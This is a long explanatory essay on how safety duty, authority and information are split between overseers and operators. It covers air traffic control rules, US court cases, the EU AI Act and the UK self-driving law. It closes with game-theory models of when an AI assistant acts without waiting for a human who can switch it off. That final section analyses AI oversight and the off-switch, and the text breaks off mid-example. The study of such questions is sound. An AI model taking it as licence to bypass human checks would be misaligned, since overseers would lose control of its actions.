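# Dividing safety duties between an overseer with partial information and a better-informed operator

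## Duty, authority and information in a supervised operation

In a supervised operation, one party (the operator) carries out a task while another (the overseer) sets, approves or blocks its actions from outside. The operator may be a pilot, a driverless car or an AI agent that runs commands on a company's servers. The overseer may be an air traffic controller, a remote assistant watching the car's cameras or a program that checks each command before it runs. Both usually guard the same safety margin, the buffer between normal operation and harm. For two aircraft on a radar screen, the margin is commonly 5 nautical miles in cruise or 3 near an airport, or else 1,000 feet vertically.

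It is not obvious who should be responsible for that margin. The overseer works through instruments and messages, which leave things out. The operator is on the spot and knows more about some hazards but much less about others, though people tend to assume that whoever is on the spot knows more. Air traffic control has hazards of both kinds, and its rule-makers have had to decide for a century who keeps aircraft apart.

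### What the controller and the pilot can each see

Take one controller at a radar screen and one airline pilot descending at night toward a busy airport.

| | Controller | Pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Other traffic | Position, height and track of every aircraft that the surveillance equipment picks up, over tens of miles | Whatever shows through the windows or on the cockpit traffic display, plus radio calls |
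| Terrain | A map on the radar display, which can include the lowest altitudes for steering aircraft by radar | The ground itself in clear air; charts and warning equipment in cloud |
| Weather | Rain intensity across the area, but no turbulence | Turbulence, ice and visibility at the aircraft, and often a radar picture of the weather ahead |
| Fuel | Nothing until the pilot reports it | Quantity remaining and rate of use |
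| Intentions | Flight plans and clearances for all known aircraft | The crew's own plan; other crews' plans only from radio calls |
| Aircraft condition | Only what shows in the flight path or what the pilot reports | Engine and system readings, and how the aircraft handles |

Who has "fuller awareness" depends on the hazard. A controller may clearly see an aircraft two miles ahead of a pilot who can't pick it out against city lights. The pilot may know exactly how much fuel is left, while the same controller doesn't know that the crew is running short.

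Some of these entries are less reliable than they look. Much of the controller's traffic picture comes from equipment aboard the aircraft, chiefly the transponder, a radio device that answers radar signals with an identity code and an altitude. That equipment can be wrong. Under the *Pilot/Controller Glossary* (2026) of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which both regulates flying and runs air traffic control, the controller tells the pilot to switch off the automatic altitude report if it differs by 300 feet or more from the altitude the pilot gives by voice. Existing radar also cannot detect turbulence, so controllers pass on the intensity of precipitation, which correlates with it, and pilots who have flown through turbulence report it themselves. To ask what a pilot plans to do, controllers use the standard radio phrase "advise intentions".

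The information pilots get from controllers is also incomplete. The FAA classes warnings about nearby traffic as an additional service, which controllers provide when higher-priority duties, radar limits and radio congestion allow. A controller may stop providing them without giving the pilot a reason, so the absence of a warning is weak evidence that no other aircraft are nearby.

### Duty, authority and information as separate things

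Duty here means the obligation, fixed in advance, to maintain the safety margin. Authority is the power to choose or stop the action that affects the margin. Information is what a party can observe about the risk, and a party has a partial view when it can't observe something the risk depends on. Different parties can hold each of the three. When two airliners are flying in cloud, for example, the controller has the duty to keep them apart, each pilot flies the aircraft and has final authority in an emergency, and the controller and pilots each have only part of the relevant information.

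Duty also differs from blame. People assign duties before the flight and blame after the accident, and the two may fall on different parties. *Models for Responsibility Assignment*, by the software engineer Ian Sommerville, separates responsibility for making something happen from "consequential" responsibility, which determines who gets the blame or the credit. In his account, only a person, a role or an organisation can be blamed. A company can give software the task of keeping a margin, but if the software fails, the blame must fall on a person or an institution. That need not be whoever had the task. If a security guard follows the procedure and an intruder still gets in, the fault may lie with the person who wrote the procedure.

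Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, similarly distinguish role responsibility, the duties for which a person is accountable, from causal responsibility, the person's actual contribution to what happened. (Sommerville instead uses "causal responsibility" for the task itself.) The two can differ widely because an organisation grants authority beforehand, while a person's contribution depends on how events turn out. Someone with full authority to override a machine may still have little effect on the probability of harm.

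A person can also have information without authority, and ordinary language hides the difference. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) objects to the phrase "human in the loop" for this reason. Among colleagues, being in the loop means being kept informed, normally with no expectation of acting. In engineering, a control loop carries an instruction back to the machine. A vendor can therefore keep a person informed and let customers imagine that the person has control. The paper argues about words and concepts and presents no new measurements, but it raises good questions about any such arrangement that a formal right to intervene does not answer: what the person can see, when the person can intervene, and whether intervening has any meaningful effect.

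### From clearances to runtime monitors

Aviation has several standard ways of parcelling out the three things, and software engineers have built something close to one of them.

A clearance is permission from air traffic control to proceed on stated terms, such as a route and an altitude, in controlled airspace. The FAA defines its purpose as preventing collisions between "known aircraft", so it does not cover aircraft the controller is unaware of. The pilot may not depart from the clearance except in an emergency or after getting an amended one. But the pilot may ask for a different clearance when information in the cockpit shows that another course is more practicable, and must ask if, in the pilot's opinion, the clearance would put the aircraft in jeopardy. So the overseer keeps most of the authority over the route, while the operator can use its extra knowledge to seek changes. This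 helps only if the pilot recognises the danger and there is time to discuss it.

Under radar separation, the controller watches two aircraft on the screen and assigns headings, altitudes or speeds that keep them the required distance apart. Neither pilot needs to see the other aircraft. The arrangement works in cloud because the controller, who has the best view of the traffic, has the duty to keep them apart.

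Visual separation replaces the radar distance with somebody's eyes. Either a tower controller watches both aircraft and instructs them, or a pilot takes on the task of staying clear of the other one. The pilot's version follows a script in the FAA's *Visual Separation*, part of its standing order to controllers:

1. The controller tells the pilot the other aircraft's position, direction and type and, unless it is obvious, what it intends to do.
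2. The pilot confirms that the aircraft is in sight.
3. The controller instructs the pilot to maintain visual separation from it.

A pilot can shorten this by volunteering that the traffic is in sight and that he or she will maintain visual separation. The controller may then approve, but only if the pilot has stated both. If the courses converge, the controller tells the other aircraft about the arrangement. The controller must also warn the pilots if their radar targets look likely to merge. Another approved form of separation must be in place before and after visual separation is used.

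The pilot is now responsible for staying clear of the other aircraft, but the controller still has the radar picture. This transfer of duty depends on the pilot's report of having the other aircraft in sight, which the controller cannot fully check because the pilot may be looking at the wrong one. Regulators have become warier of this arrangement. According to the trade publication The Air Current, the FAA permanently suspended visual separation between helicopters and airplanes around most of the busiest US airports in March 2026, after scrutiny that followed the 2025 mid-air collision in Washington.

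A resolution advisory goes directly to the pilots, bypassing the controller. The collision-avoidance system on board an airliner interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft and estimates how soon each could come dangerously close. If the time is short, it instructs the pilots to climb, descend or hold a vertical rate. When both aircraft carry the system, the two units coordinate so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. During those few seconds, the system's estimate of how the aircraft are converging is often better than that of anyone involved, though in most aircraft the pilots still have to fly the manoeuvre. The controller usually learns of the advisory when a pilot reports it by radio, and until then may be giving an instruction based on the older plan.

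The runtime monitor is the software counterpart of the controller. It checks each proposed action during operation and allows, changes or blocks it. For example, when a machine-learning planner steers a delivery drone, the monitor predicts before each move where the drone would end up and checks whether it would keep the required distance from obstacles. If the move fails the check, the drone switches to a simple fallback manoeuvre that engineers have checked in advance, such as stopping and hovering.

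That is much like a controller issuing clearances one at a time, several times a second. The two differ in how information reaches the overseer. A pilot who knows something the controller does not can ask for a different clearance and explain why, whereas a planner can do so only if the designers built a channel for it. A controller may also notice a strained voice or an odd turn that no checklist mentions. A monitor tests only the quantities its designers chose, using the sensors they connected, and this limits what anyone can prove about it.

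### Three ways the division fails

An overseer can have a duty to keep an operation safe without having the information needed to do it. An air traffic controller who steers a flight clear of other traffic can send it into turbulence that no radar displays. A monitor meant to keep a drone off power lines cannot do so if its sensor misses thin wires. Sommerville calls this misassigned responsibility, where the holder lacks the competence or resources to do what the duty requires. Douer and Meyer raise a less visible version, in which everything a person knows about an event comes through an automated system. Such a supervisor may have plenty of data but no way to tell whether any of it is true.

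The duty can also pass to an operator who lacks information the overseer has. A pilot who has accepted visual separation may lose sight of the other aircraft in haze, or may have been watching the wrong one, while the controller's screen shows two targets closing. The FAA's requirement to warn of merging targets helps, but a pilot who gets only a warning still has to find the other aircraft, with less time to do it. A company can easily make the same mistake with software if it tells an AI agent to avoid risky changes when only the company knows which server holds the customer records.

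Each party may also believe that the other holds the duty. Sommerville says this can happen when designers consider only normal operation and assign nobody to handle exceptions, or when an organisation assigns the job on paper but never tells the person who has it. It can also happen over the radio. A pilot who says "traffic in sight" may mean only that the other aircraft is visible, while the controller hears an offer to stay clear of it. To prevent this misunderstanding, a pilot who volunteers to stay clear must state both that the traffic is in sight and that they will keep clear of it. Having both parties act is not necessarily safer. Sommerville lists duplicated responsibility as a separate weakness because two holders may interpret the task differently. A controller could in principle tell a crew to descend just as the collision-avoidance system instructs them to climb.

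The right repair depends on whether duty, authority or information has failed. A better sensor helps an overseer who cannot see the hazard, but two parties who each think the other is watching need an explicit handover.

### The responsibility-authority double bind

A person can also have a duty without the authority to carry it out. *Operating at the Sharp End*, a 1994 chapter by Cook and Woods on how accidents develop in medicine and other hazardous work, describes practitioners who are responsible for an outcome but lack the authority to take the actions they see as necessary. Cook and Woods call this the responsibility-authority double bind. Sommerville gives an office example, in which a manager has to cut a department's costs but headquarters makes all the staffing decisions.

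Cook and Woods take their main example from Hirschhorn's study of a US nuclear power plant. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 the regulator encouraged utilities to write detailed work procedures, and this plant's management required staff to follow them to the letter. The procedures were incomplete and in places contradictory, and situations came up that their writers had not foreseen. Workers were in the wrong whether they broke a procedure, even a bad one, or followed one that turned out to be inadequate. They could ask for changes, but the process was slow. Many held licences and faced personal fines for errors. They coped by running a covert system of work, which one of them described as "doing what the boss wanted, not what he said".

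A machine can create the same bind even if its official role is only to advise. *Behind Human Error*, a longer work that shares much of its text with the chapter, describes an expert system that asks a human for data, diagnoses the problem and recommends an action. The human is still responsible for the result, but the machine has effective authority because it controls how the problem gets solved. After a bad outcome, the human can be judged wrong for rejecting correct advice, accepting faulty advice, or rightly distrusting the advice but failing to find a better answer. Investigators know the outcome, but the human had to judge the advice without knowing it.

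Cook and Woods call the research limited but consistent in finding that such splits weaken a system's ability to handle surprises. The support consists only of Hirschhorn's study and work on expert systems of the 1980s, and because the two publications overlap heavily, the second adds little independent confirmation of the first. The mechanism is plausible and the plant example is vivid, but neither provides a failure rate or a comparison with plants that were run differently.

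One response, which *Behind Human Error* credits to the aviation researcher Charles Billings, is that people who remain responsible for safety must keep effective authority. An override button gives its owner effective authority only if the owner knows when to press it and has time to do so. Douer and Meyer put this into a mathematical model and applied it to an automated weapon system with a human in the engagement process. The human's share of causal responsibility was often low, even when the human had major functions. Douer and Meyer assume that the behaviour of person and machine is stable and fully known, and they leave out timing, so their results would not apply directly to a cockpit or a control room, where conditions change by the minute.

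## How rules and courts divide the duty

Section 91.3 of the US federal aviation regulations makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and the final authority on its operation. In an emergency that needs immediate action, the pilot may break the general flight rules as far as the emergency requires. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency whose standards most national rules follow, also gives the pilot final authority.

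Controllers have duties as well. The FAA's *Pilot/Controller Roles and Responsibilities*, part of its Aeronautical Information Manual for pilots, lists the pilot's and the controller's tasks for each common procedure. The FAA made many of these tasks overlap so that one party can often compensate if the other fails. That works only if the second party can detect the failure, and for many hazards the pilot and the controller see different evidence.

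Some procedures assign each party the duties that match what it can observe. In a contact approach, a pilot on an instrument flight plan leaves the published approach and finds the airport by looking at the ground. The pilot must ask for this approach because the controller may not suggest it. By asking, the pilot confirms that the aircraft is clear of cloud with at least a mile of visibility, and becomes responsible for avoiding obstacles. The controller checks that the reported ground visibility at the airport is at least a mile, and keeps other instrument traffic away.

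A controller may also assign a speed, but the pilot can decline one outside the aircraft's safe range. At 39,000 feet and above, where that range can be narrow, the controller needs the pilot's consent before assigning a speed.

The main hazards divide as follows under US rules.

| Hazard | Who holds the duty | When it passes | What the holder needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another aircraft on an instrument flight plan | Controller | To a pilot who accepts visual separation; lapses during a resolution advisory | Position and altitude of both aircraft |
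| An aircraft the controller doesn't know about | Pilot, when the weather allows a lookout | Stays with the pilot | Whatever the crew can see |
| An aircraft the pilot has agreed to avoid by sight | Pilot | Ends when the paths diverge; the controller must step in on learning that the targets will merge | Which aircraft it is and how it is moving |
| Turbulence in another aircraft's wake | Controller, where the rules require wake spacing | To a pilot who accepts visual separation | Type and path of the aircraft ahead |
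| Terrain, on radar headings under instrument rules | Controller | On a published route, the pilot follows the published minimum altitudes | Lowest safe altitude in that area, and the aircraft's real altitude |
| Terrain, under visual rules at an altitude the pilot chose | Pilot | Stays with the pilot | The ground ahead |
| A collision seconds away | Pilots, following the resolution advisory | Back to the controller after the manoeuvre | The advisory |
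| An airline flight that should not depart or continue | Dispatcher and captain | The captain commands in flight; the dispatcher keeps monitoring | Weather, fuel, airports and the state of the aircraft |

### Keeping aircraft apart

Pilots fly under one of two sets of rules. Under instrument flight rules (IFR), they follow a clearance and may enter cloud. Under visual flight rules (VFR), they stay in clear air and look out for other aircraft, often without talking to a controller. A clearance provides standard separation only between IFR flights, and VFR flights may be nearby without the controllers' knowledge. The FAA therefore makes IFR pilots directly responsible for avoiding other aircraft whenever the weather permits. The operator gets this duty because the overseer has a partial view, but the operator may not be able to see what the overseer misses. A small aircraft that doesn't appear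 on radar may be just as hard to spot from an airliner's cockpit.

A pilot who accepts visual separation agrees to manoeuvre as necessary to avoid the other aircraft, and keeps that duty until the two flight paths diverge. A pilot who loses sight of the other aircraft, or can't accept the responsibility for any other reason, must promptly tell the controller. The controller therefore depends on the pilot to report that visual separation has failed, but a pilot who has been watching the wrong aircraft has no reason to make that report.

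Handovers between controllers are stricter than visual separation, in which the controller passes a conflict to the pilot to resolve. The FAA's *General Control*, a chapter of the controller handbook, lets a controller pass an aircraft to a colleague only after eliminating any potential conflict with other aircraft that the first controller is separating.

The pilot also accepts responsibility for avoiding the other aircraft's wake, the spinning air that trails from its wings and can roll a smaller aircraft over. Pilots normally cannot see a wake, so when handing over this duty the controller must also give the position and direction of the aircraft ahead, its altitude if known, and a caution about its wake. Visual separation is not available behind the largest class of aircraft, which the FAA calls "super".

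ICAO's standards are stricter than the US procedure about letting pilots separate themselves. They allow a controller to clear an IFR flight to maintain its own separation in clear weather, but only in daylight and in certain classes of airspace, and only if the pilot asks and the other pilot agrees. The US procedure does not require the other pilot's agreement.

Until 28 October 2026, a controller who saw after the handover that two radar targets were likely to merge had to advise the pilots. Since then, the FAA has required controllers to prevent targets from merging with less than 500 feet of vertical separation while a pilot is applying visual separation. A controller who becomes aware that this will happen must issue instructions that restore approved separation, such as a turn or an altitude limit. The FAA chose 500 feet because it counts anything closer as a near mid-air collision.

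The controller's extra information now creates a duty to act, not just a duty to warn as before. The pilot remains responsible for staying clear, so for a while the two duties overlap. The controller's duty still depends on noticing that the aircraft are converging. The rule does not cover tower controllers when they separate aircraft by sight, because watching for merging targets is a radar controller's job.

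### The 2026 restriction on helicopters

On 18 March 2026, the FAA's *Interim Helicopter Separation Procedures* (2026) ended the use of visual separation, by either pilots or tower controllers, where a helicopter crosses the path of arriving or departing aircraft in busy airspace. The notice also covers powered-lift aircraft, which take off vertically and then fly on wings. "Busy airspace" here means Class B and Class C, the controlled zones around large and medium-sized airports, and terminal radar service areas, where controllers offer a similar service around some other airports.

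Controllers must instead use radar to keep the aircraft a specified distance apart. NPR's *FAA tightens safety rules for helicopters and planes around major airports* (2026) quoted the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, as blaming an "overreliance" on pilots seeing and avoiding each other. The FAA cited two recent close calls, between a commercial jet and a police helicopter at San Antonio in February and between a Beechcraft 99 and a helicopter at Burbank in March. They came about a year after the collision near Washington that had prompted the scrutiny. In a notice issued before any of these events, the FAA had listed improper visual separation by both controllers and pilots among the five biggest contributors to risk in US airspace.

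The March notice was an interim measure due to lapse on 24 December, although The Air Current described the suspension as permanent. The FAA made the suspension permanent, effective 24 December, in a notice dated 24 November, *Helicopter Separation Procedures* (JO 7110.808, 2026). The agency rated the original hazard as medium risk with a trend toward high, and judged that the restriction had worked. It gave no incident counts from before or after March, so outsiders can't tell from the notice how far the risk fell or whether the extra radar work created new problems for controllers.

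Under the March wording, controllers in terminal airspace could still use visual separation for other pairs of aircraft below 18,000 feet. The November wording also limits this to altitudes up to 10,000 feet, except for aircraft on visual approaches.

A second notice of 24 November, JO 7110.809, concerns controllers' warnings about nearby traffic. Walsh (2026), in *FAA Makes Helicopter Separation Ban Permanent*, reported that the notice removes a statement from the controller handbook that no minimum separation applies to VFR aircraft outside Class B, Class C and terminal radar service areas. That statement had been wrong since October, when the FAA's *Separation* (2026) introduced a minimum between VFR and IFR aircraft in that airspace. Controllers must still issue a traffic advisory when they judge that two aircraft may come too close.

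A controller providing radar service there can now separate the two visually, by 500 feet vertically, or by keeping their radar targets from touching. If the controller uses the radar targets and the aircraft will pass within a mile and a half of each other laterally, both must be on courses or headings the controller assigned. The FAA exempts aircraft in an airport's local VFR traffic pattern. It also requires no separation between a VFR helicopter and another helicopter; controllers give them only advisories and safety alerts.

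Together, the 2026 changes shift more of the duty to controllers with radar, but only for particular encounters. Pilots everywhere must still look out and avoid what they see.

### Terrain and the duty to speak up

When a controller steers an IFR flight by radar, the controller takes on most of the duty to keep it clear of terrain. The aircraft may be in cloud and away from any published route, so the pilot can't rely on the minimum altitudes published for those routes. The controller must keep it at or above the minimum vectoring altitude, the lowest the FAA permits for radar steering in each area. The pilot must still question a heading or altitude that seems wrong. A VFR pilot who accepts a radar heading but chooses the altitude remains responsible for avoiding terrain.

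ICAO reaches much the same division from the opposite starting point. Its procedures for air traffic management say that preventing collisions with the ground is not an objective of air traffic control, so pilots must make sure that a clearance keeps them safe from terrain. But when a controller vectors an IFR flight or gives it a direct routing off its established route, the controller must keep it the required distance from obstacles. Under both sets of rules, the party that picks an unpublished path takes on more of the duty to check for terrain and obstacles below it.

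As a backstop, a controller must issue a safety alert immediately on becoming aware of an aircraft that the controller judges to be unsafely close to terrain, an obstacle or another aircraft. The annotated version of the handbook's *Safety Alert* paragraph makes the alert a first priority once the controller "observes and recognizes" the danger. Workload, traffic volume and the limits of the radar all affect whether a controller could reasonably have recognised it. The controller must stay vigilant, but the FAA does not promise pilots that a controller will notice every descent toward terrain.

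The same paragraph deals with one way divided duties fail. A controller who sees an unsafe situation involving an aircraft that is mainly someone else's responsibility may not assume that person has also seen it, and must inform the appropriate controller.

A controller may stop issuing alerts once the pilot reports taking action or having the other aircraft in sight. But the pilot may be honestly mistaken about seeing the other aircraft, and the controller then stops warning about a danger that still exists.

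### When an advisory suspends the controller's duty

The controller's separation duty lapses briefly when an aircraft follows a resolution advisory from its traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS). Under *TCAS Resolution Advisories*, a paragraph of the US controller handbook, the controller is not responsible for providing approved separation between the aircraft and other aircraft, airspace or terrain once it has begun its manoeuvre. The pilot may depart from the clearance to follow the advisory and must notify the controller as soon as possible.

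After the 2002 collision over Überlingen, where one crew obeyed the controller instead of its on-board collision-avoidance system, ICAO made it explicit that pilots should follow the system's advisory even against a controller's instruction. This is partly because the system has better information. *ACAS*, a guidance document for controllers, explains that the system has more accurate altitude data than the radar and reassesses the strength of its advisory every second.

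Under ICAO's procedures, the controller's responsibility ends when the aircraft departs from its clearance to comply with an advisory, or when the pilot reports one. It resumes once the controller has acknowledged a report that the aircraft is back on its clearance, or has issued a new clearance that the crew has acknowledged. The FAA's manual, which Angle of Attack's *AIM Decoded* reprints, has three events that can restore the US controller's duty:

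- The aircraft returns to its assigned altitude and course.
- The controller issues alternative instructions.
- A crew member reports that the manoeuvre is complete.

Under both versions, the duty can lapse as soon as the aircraft begins to move, a few seconds before the controller hears about the advisory. The moment the duty resumes is easier to observe, particularly in ICAO's version, where every way of resuming it includes a spoken acknowledgment.

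The controller is still responsible for separating all other aircraft. A neighbouring crew may not know about the manoeuvre, so the controller must keep giving it instructions and warnings. The FAA's *JO 7110.65Y CHG 3* (2020) also clarified that controllers may give traffic advisories and safety alerts to the aircraft following the advisory.

Pilots retain their final authority here too, and can use it to ignore an advisory. But in an advisory circular quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, the FAA warned that a crew that does not respond "effectively takes responsibility".

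### The dispatcher and the captain

At US airlines, a second overseer, the aircraft dispatcher, monitors the flight from the airline's operations centre. Under part 121 of the federal regulations, which governs scheduled airlines, the dispatcher and the captain are jointly responsible for planning the flight, delaying it and releasing it for departure. Both sign the release, and each may sign only if they believe the flight can be made safely, so either can stop a departure by refusing.

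Before departure, the regulations also require the dispatcher to give the captain all available reports on airport conditions and navigation equipment that may affect the flight's safety, along with weather reports and forecasts. During the flight, the dispatcher must pass on any further information about weather or failed facilities that could affect safety. These rules come closer than most of the air traffic rules to making the better-informed party share what it knows, because the dispatcher must supply the information without being asked.

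The captain has full command in the air. But the captain may not continue toward the planned airport if either the captain or the dispatcher thinks the flight cannot be completed safely, unless the captain believes there is no safer course. If the dispatcher discovers an emergency first, the dispatcher must advise the captain and find out what the captain decides. A dispatcher who can't reach the aircraft must declare an emergency and take whatever action is needed.

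Having both the dispatcher and the captain sign provides only limited protection against an error they share. If the forecast is wrong, for example, both will probably rely on it.

### What courts ask each party to know

Relatives of people killed in US air accidents can sue the government for a controller's negligence under the Federal Tort Claims Act. The government often answers that the pilot had final authority. Courts accept that authority but hold that pilots and controllers owe concurrent duties of care, so negligence by one does not by itself excuse the other.

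How courts divide the duty between a pilot and a controller depends heavily on what each knew. In *Hartz v. United States* (1968), a controller cleared a light aircraft for take-off behind an airliner with only a brief caution about propeller wash, and the light aircraft crashed in the airliner's wake. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed a judgment for the government. It reasoned that a pilot is responsible only for facts he knew, or should have known by taking proper care. The controller understood the danger behind the airliner but did not adequately warn the pilot.

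The Second Circuit applied similar reasoning to weather in *Ingham v. Eastern Air Lines* (1967). An Eastern airliner had crashed while landing in fog at New York's Idlewild airport, now John F. Kennedy. Visibility had dropped from a mile to three-quarters of a mile, and the controllers had not told the crew. The court held the government liable alongside the airline. The controllers had newer information, which the crew needed to decide whether to continue.

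In *Spaulding v. United States* (1972), the Ninth Circuit limited a controller's duty to warn to dangers that are reasonably apparent to the controller and would not be apparent to a careful pilot. That test depends closely on what each of them knows, and it can favour the government. After a Delta airliner crashed in a thunderstorm at Dallas/Fort Worth in 1985, the airline argued that controllers should have passed on more about the weather. The first officer had remarked on lightning ahead shortly before the crash. The trial judge held the crew legally responsible and the government not liable, and the Fifth Circuit affirmed in 1991.

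The low-altitude alert is a harder case, because the controller may have the relevant data on a screen without having taken it in. The issue divided the Third Circuit in *Redhead v. United States* (1982), where the majority upheld a judgment for the government and the dissent disagreed about the controller's failure to issue an alert. The FAA's wording leaves room for this disagreement. If the duty begins only when a controller recognises the danger, an inattentive controller could appear to have no duty, but if it begins when the danger appears on the screen, the controller is answerable for every figure there, however heavy the workload. The FAA's references to vigilance and reasonable recognition set a standard somewhere between the two, which a judge has to apply to the facts of each accident.

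The clearest division of fault came after a collision over Cerritos, California, in 1986. A private pilot had flown a Piper into controlled airspace without permission and struck an Aeroméxico airliner. The Piper had no equipment to report its altitude, and the controller, who was occupied with another intruding aircraft, did not warn the airliner about it. A jury assigned half the fault to the government, half to the Piper's pilot, and none to the airliner's crew. The Ninth Circuit upheld an equal division in *Steering Committee v. United States* (1993). The pilot's violation had helped to limit the controller's information, but the controller still had a duty to use the information that remained. Many older decisions assign no percentages, because the law at the time often made each negligent defendant liable for the whole loss.

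The 2026 restriction may affect later suits. In *See and avoid is over*, the law firm Reed Smith suggests that plaintiffs may use the FAA's admission about visual separation to argue for a higher standard of care. The title overstates the change, since pilots still have to see and avoid other aircraft. The government had already admitted liability in December 2025, in the first suit over the Washington collision. It accepted that the controller had not followed the procedure for visual separation and that the Army helicopter's crew had failed to see and avoid the airliner. Because the controller and the crew both worked for the government, it had little to gain from blaming one to protect the other.

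### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act regulates oversight of software across many industries. Article 14 requires the companies that develop high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. High-risk uses include some systems for recruitment, credit scoring and border control. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to the task must be able to:

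- understand what the system can and cannot do, and detect anomalies;
- remain aware of the tendency to rely too heavily on its output;
- interpret that output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe state.

Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The two articles therefore cover authority and some kinds of information. They place the legal duties on the developer and the user organisation, and neither makes the individual overseer answerable for harm.

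An overseer who meets the requirements on this list can still have only partial information about a case. A recruiter may understand that a screening system makes mistakes and have full power to reverse its decisions, yet know nothing about an applicant beyond the system's summary. Article 14 does not expressly require an independent source of information. For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face from a camera to a database, two qualified people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. The second person adds less protection if both look at the same blurred photograph.

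These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force that July postponed them. According to The National Law Review, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act itself lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover. Even then, Article 14 will not apply directly to most aircraft or cars, because the Act leaves them to the laws for their own sectors. The EU must take Article 14's requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws.

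### Who answers for a self-driving car in Britain

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 assigns duties more directly. It lets the government authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if the vehicle can travel safely and legally without a person controlling it, or watching it or the road in order to intervene immediately. This prevents a manufacturer from calling a car self-driving while leaving the person in the driver's seat with a duty to step in at any moment.

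Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or the software developer. That company has general responsibility for ensuring the vehicle continues to meet the self-driving test. Some vehicles will also need a "user-in-charge", a person in the vehicle who could take the controls but is not driving. While the system is driving, this person generally cannot be prosecuted for how the vehicle drives, but keeps other duties, such as having insurance.

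The car can pass the duty back to the person by issuing a transition demand, a warning to take over within a set period. The person's immunity ends when that period does, even if they have not taken the controls. The law therefore requires that the person be able to perceive the demand and have enough time to respond. Someone who has been reading for half an hour knows little about what is happening on the road, so the length of the warning determines how much they can learn before becoming responsible again.

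Vehicles that travel with no user-in-charge need a licensed operator, which must detect problems during the journey and respond to them. The operator's staff may be miles away and see the road only through the vehicle's cameras. The Act puts the duty on the company, which can improve the cameras, connection and staffing, whereas a remote worker generally cannot.

Compensation is handled separately, under the earlier Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. The insurer normally pays the victim of a crash that an insured vehicle caused while driving itself, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. The victim doesn't first have to work out whether the software, a sensor or a maintenance mistake caused the crash.

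The 2024 Act also addresses information that the companies have and the regulator lacks. A self-driving entity or licensed operator can commit an offence by withholding safety-relevant information or giving false safety-relevant information, and the offence is more serious if a death or serious injury follows. The government has been introducing the Act in stages and said in 2025 that it aimed to have the full scheme working in the second half of 2027.

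## Models of who should decide when knowledge is unequal

Rules and courts often place a duty on the party that can see the hazard. Economists and computer scientists have studied the same choice in mathematical models where two parties observe different things and one must decide whether an action goes ahead. The models are simple, and none describes an aircraft. But their main assumptions are explicit, so readers can see when the better-informed party should decide and when it should not.

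### When one party has nothing to add

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies an AI assistant that a human can switch off. Its model extends the Off-Switch Game (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017), in which the human knows everything the AI knows. In that earlier game, the AI shares the human's goals but is unsure what the human wants. It never gains by avoiding the switch, because a rational human will stop only harmful actions.

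In the newer game the human is the overseer, the AI is the operator, and each may have a partial view. The game lasts one round:

1. Chance fixes the state of the world, and each party receives its own observation of it.
2. The AI acts at once, waits for the human's decision or shuts itself off.
3. If the AI has waited, the human either allows the action or switches the AI off.
4. Both receive the same payoff, which depends on the state and on whether the action went ahead.

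A party's observations are redundant if they add nothing about the state to what the other party has observed. For the AI, this means that P(S | H, A) = P(S | H), where S is the state and H and A are the observations of the human and the AI. Garber and colleagues prove (Proposition 4.3) that the pair loses nothing by having the AI always wait if the AI's observations are redundant, or never wait if the human's are. In either case, the better-informed party cannot make a mistake that the other would have caught, even if neither knows the whole state.

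The condition is much stricter than one party knowing more than the other. A controller with a radar screen sees far more traffic than the crew of an airliner in cloud, and the crew may have almost nothing to add. In that case, the result supports giving the controller the whole decision about traffic. But if the decision also depends on turbulence, the crew's observations are no longer redundant, however much else the controller knows.

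### The File Deletion game

Garber and colleagues use a small example to show what happens when each side knows something the other doesn't. A human wants an AI assistant to delete some files. The human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system. The AI knows whether the deletion code it has obtained is legacy code, which works only on 1.0, or modern code, which works only on 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth the following:

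| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

Suppose the AI always waits. A human on version 1.0 faces an even chance of +3 or −5, an average of −1, and refuses. On version 2.0 the average is +2, so the human lets the code run. Half of the computers run version 2.0, so the overall average is +1.

Now suppose the AI runs legacy code without asking and asks the human only about modern code. The human answers as before. The code now runs in three of the four combinations, with payoffs of +3, −1 and +5. The average over all four is +1.75, and no other plan does better. The whole gain comes from running legacy code on version 1.0, which works but which the human had been blocking for fear of a crash.

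The same payoffs give the averages for two further arrangements.

| Who decides | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| The AI, every time | +0.5 |
| The human, every time | +1 |
| The AI for legacy code, the human for modern code | +1.75 |
| Either one, after they share what they know | +2 |

Neither party should control the whole decision. The AI acts alone when the worst outcome is a harmless failure and asks first when the worst outcome is a crash. The best division therefore depends on how much harm each mistake would do, as well as on who knows what.

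If the AI could send the human one word, "legacy" or "modern", the human could decide every case and reach the +2, which improves on all of the above. Garber and colleagues prove the general version: a party that can transmit its entire observation can safely hand over the entire decision. A pilot can report the remaining fuel in one sentence over the radio, but it is much harder to convey how the aircraft is handling in rough air.

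### Why informing the human can reduce deference

An AI does not always wait more often for a human who knows more, as a variant of the example shows. This variant has three equally likely versions of the operating system, and the AI observes whether the code is type A or type B.

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

At first the human sees only the first digit of the version number, so versions 1.0 and 1.1 look the same. The human refuses in both cases because the average payoff across them is negative. The AI's best plan is to wait every time, which gives an average payoff of +1.

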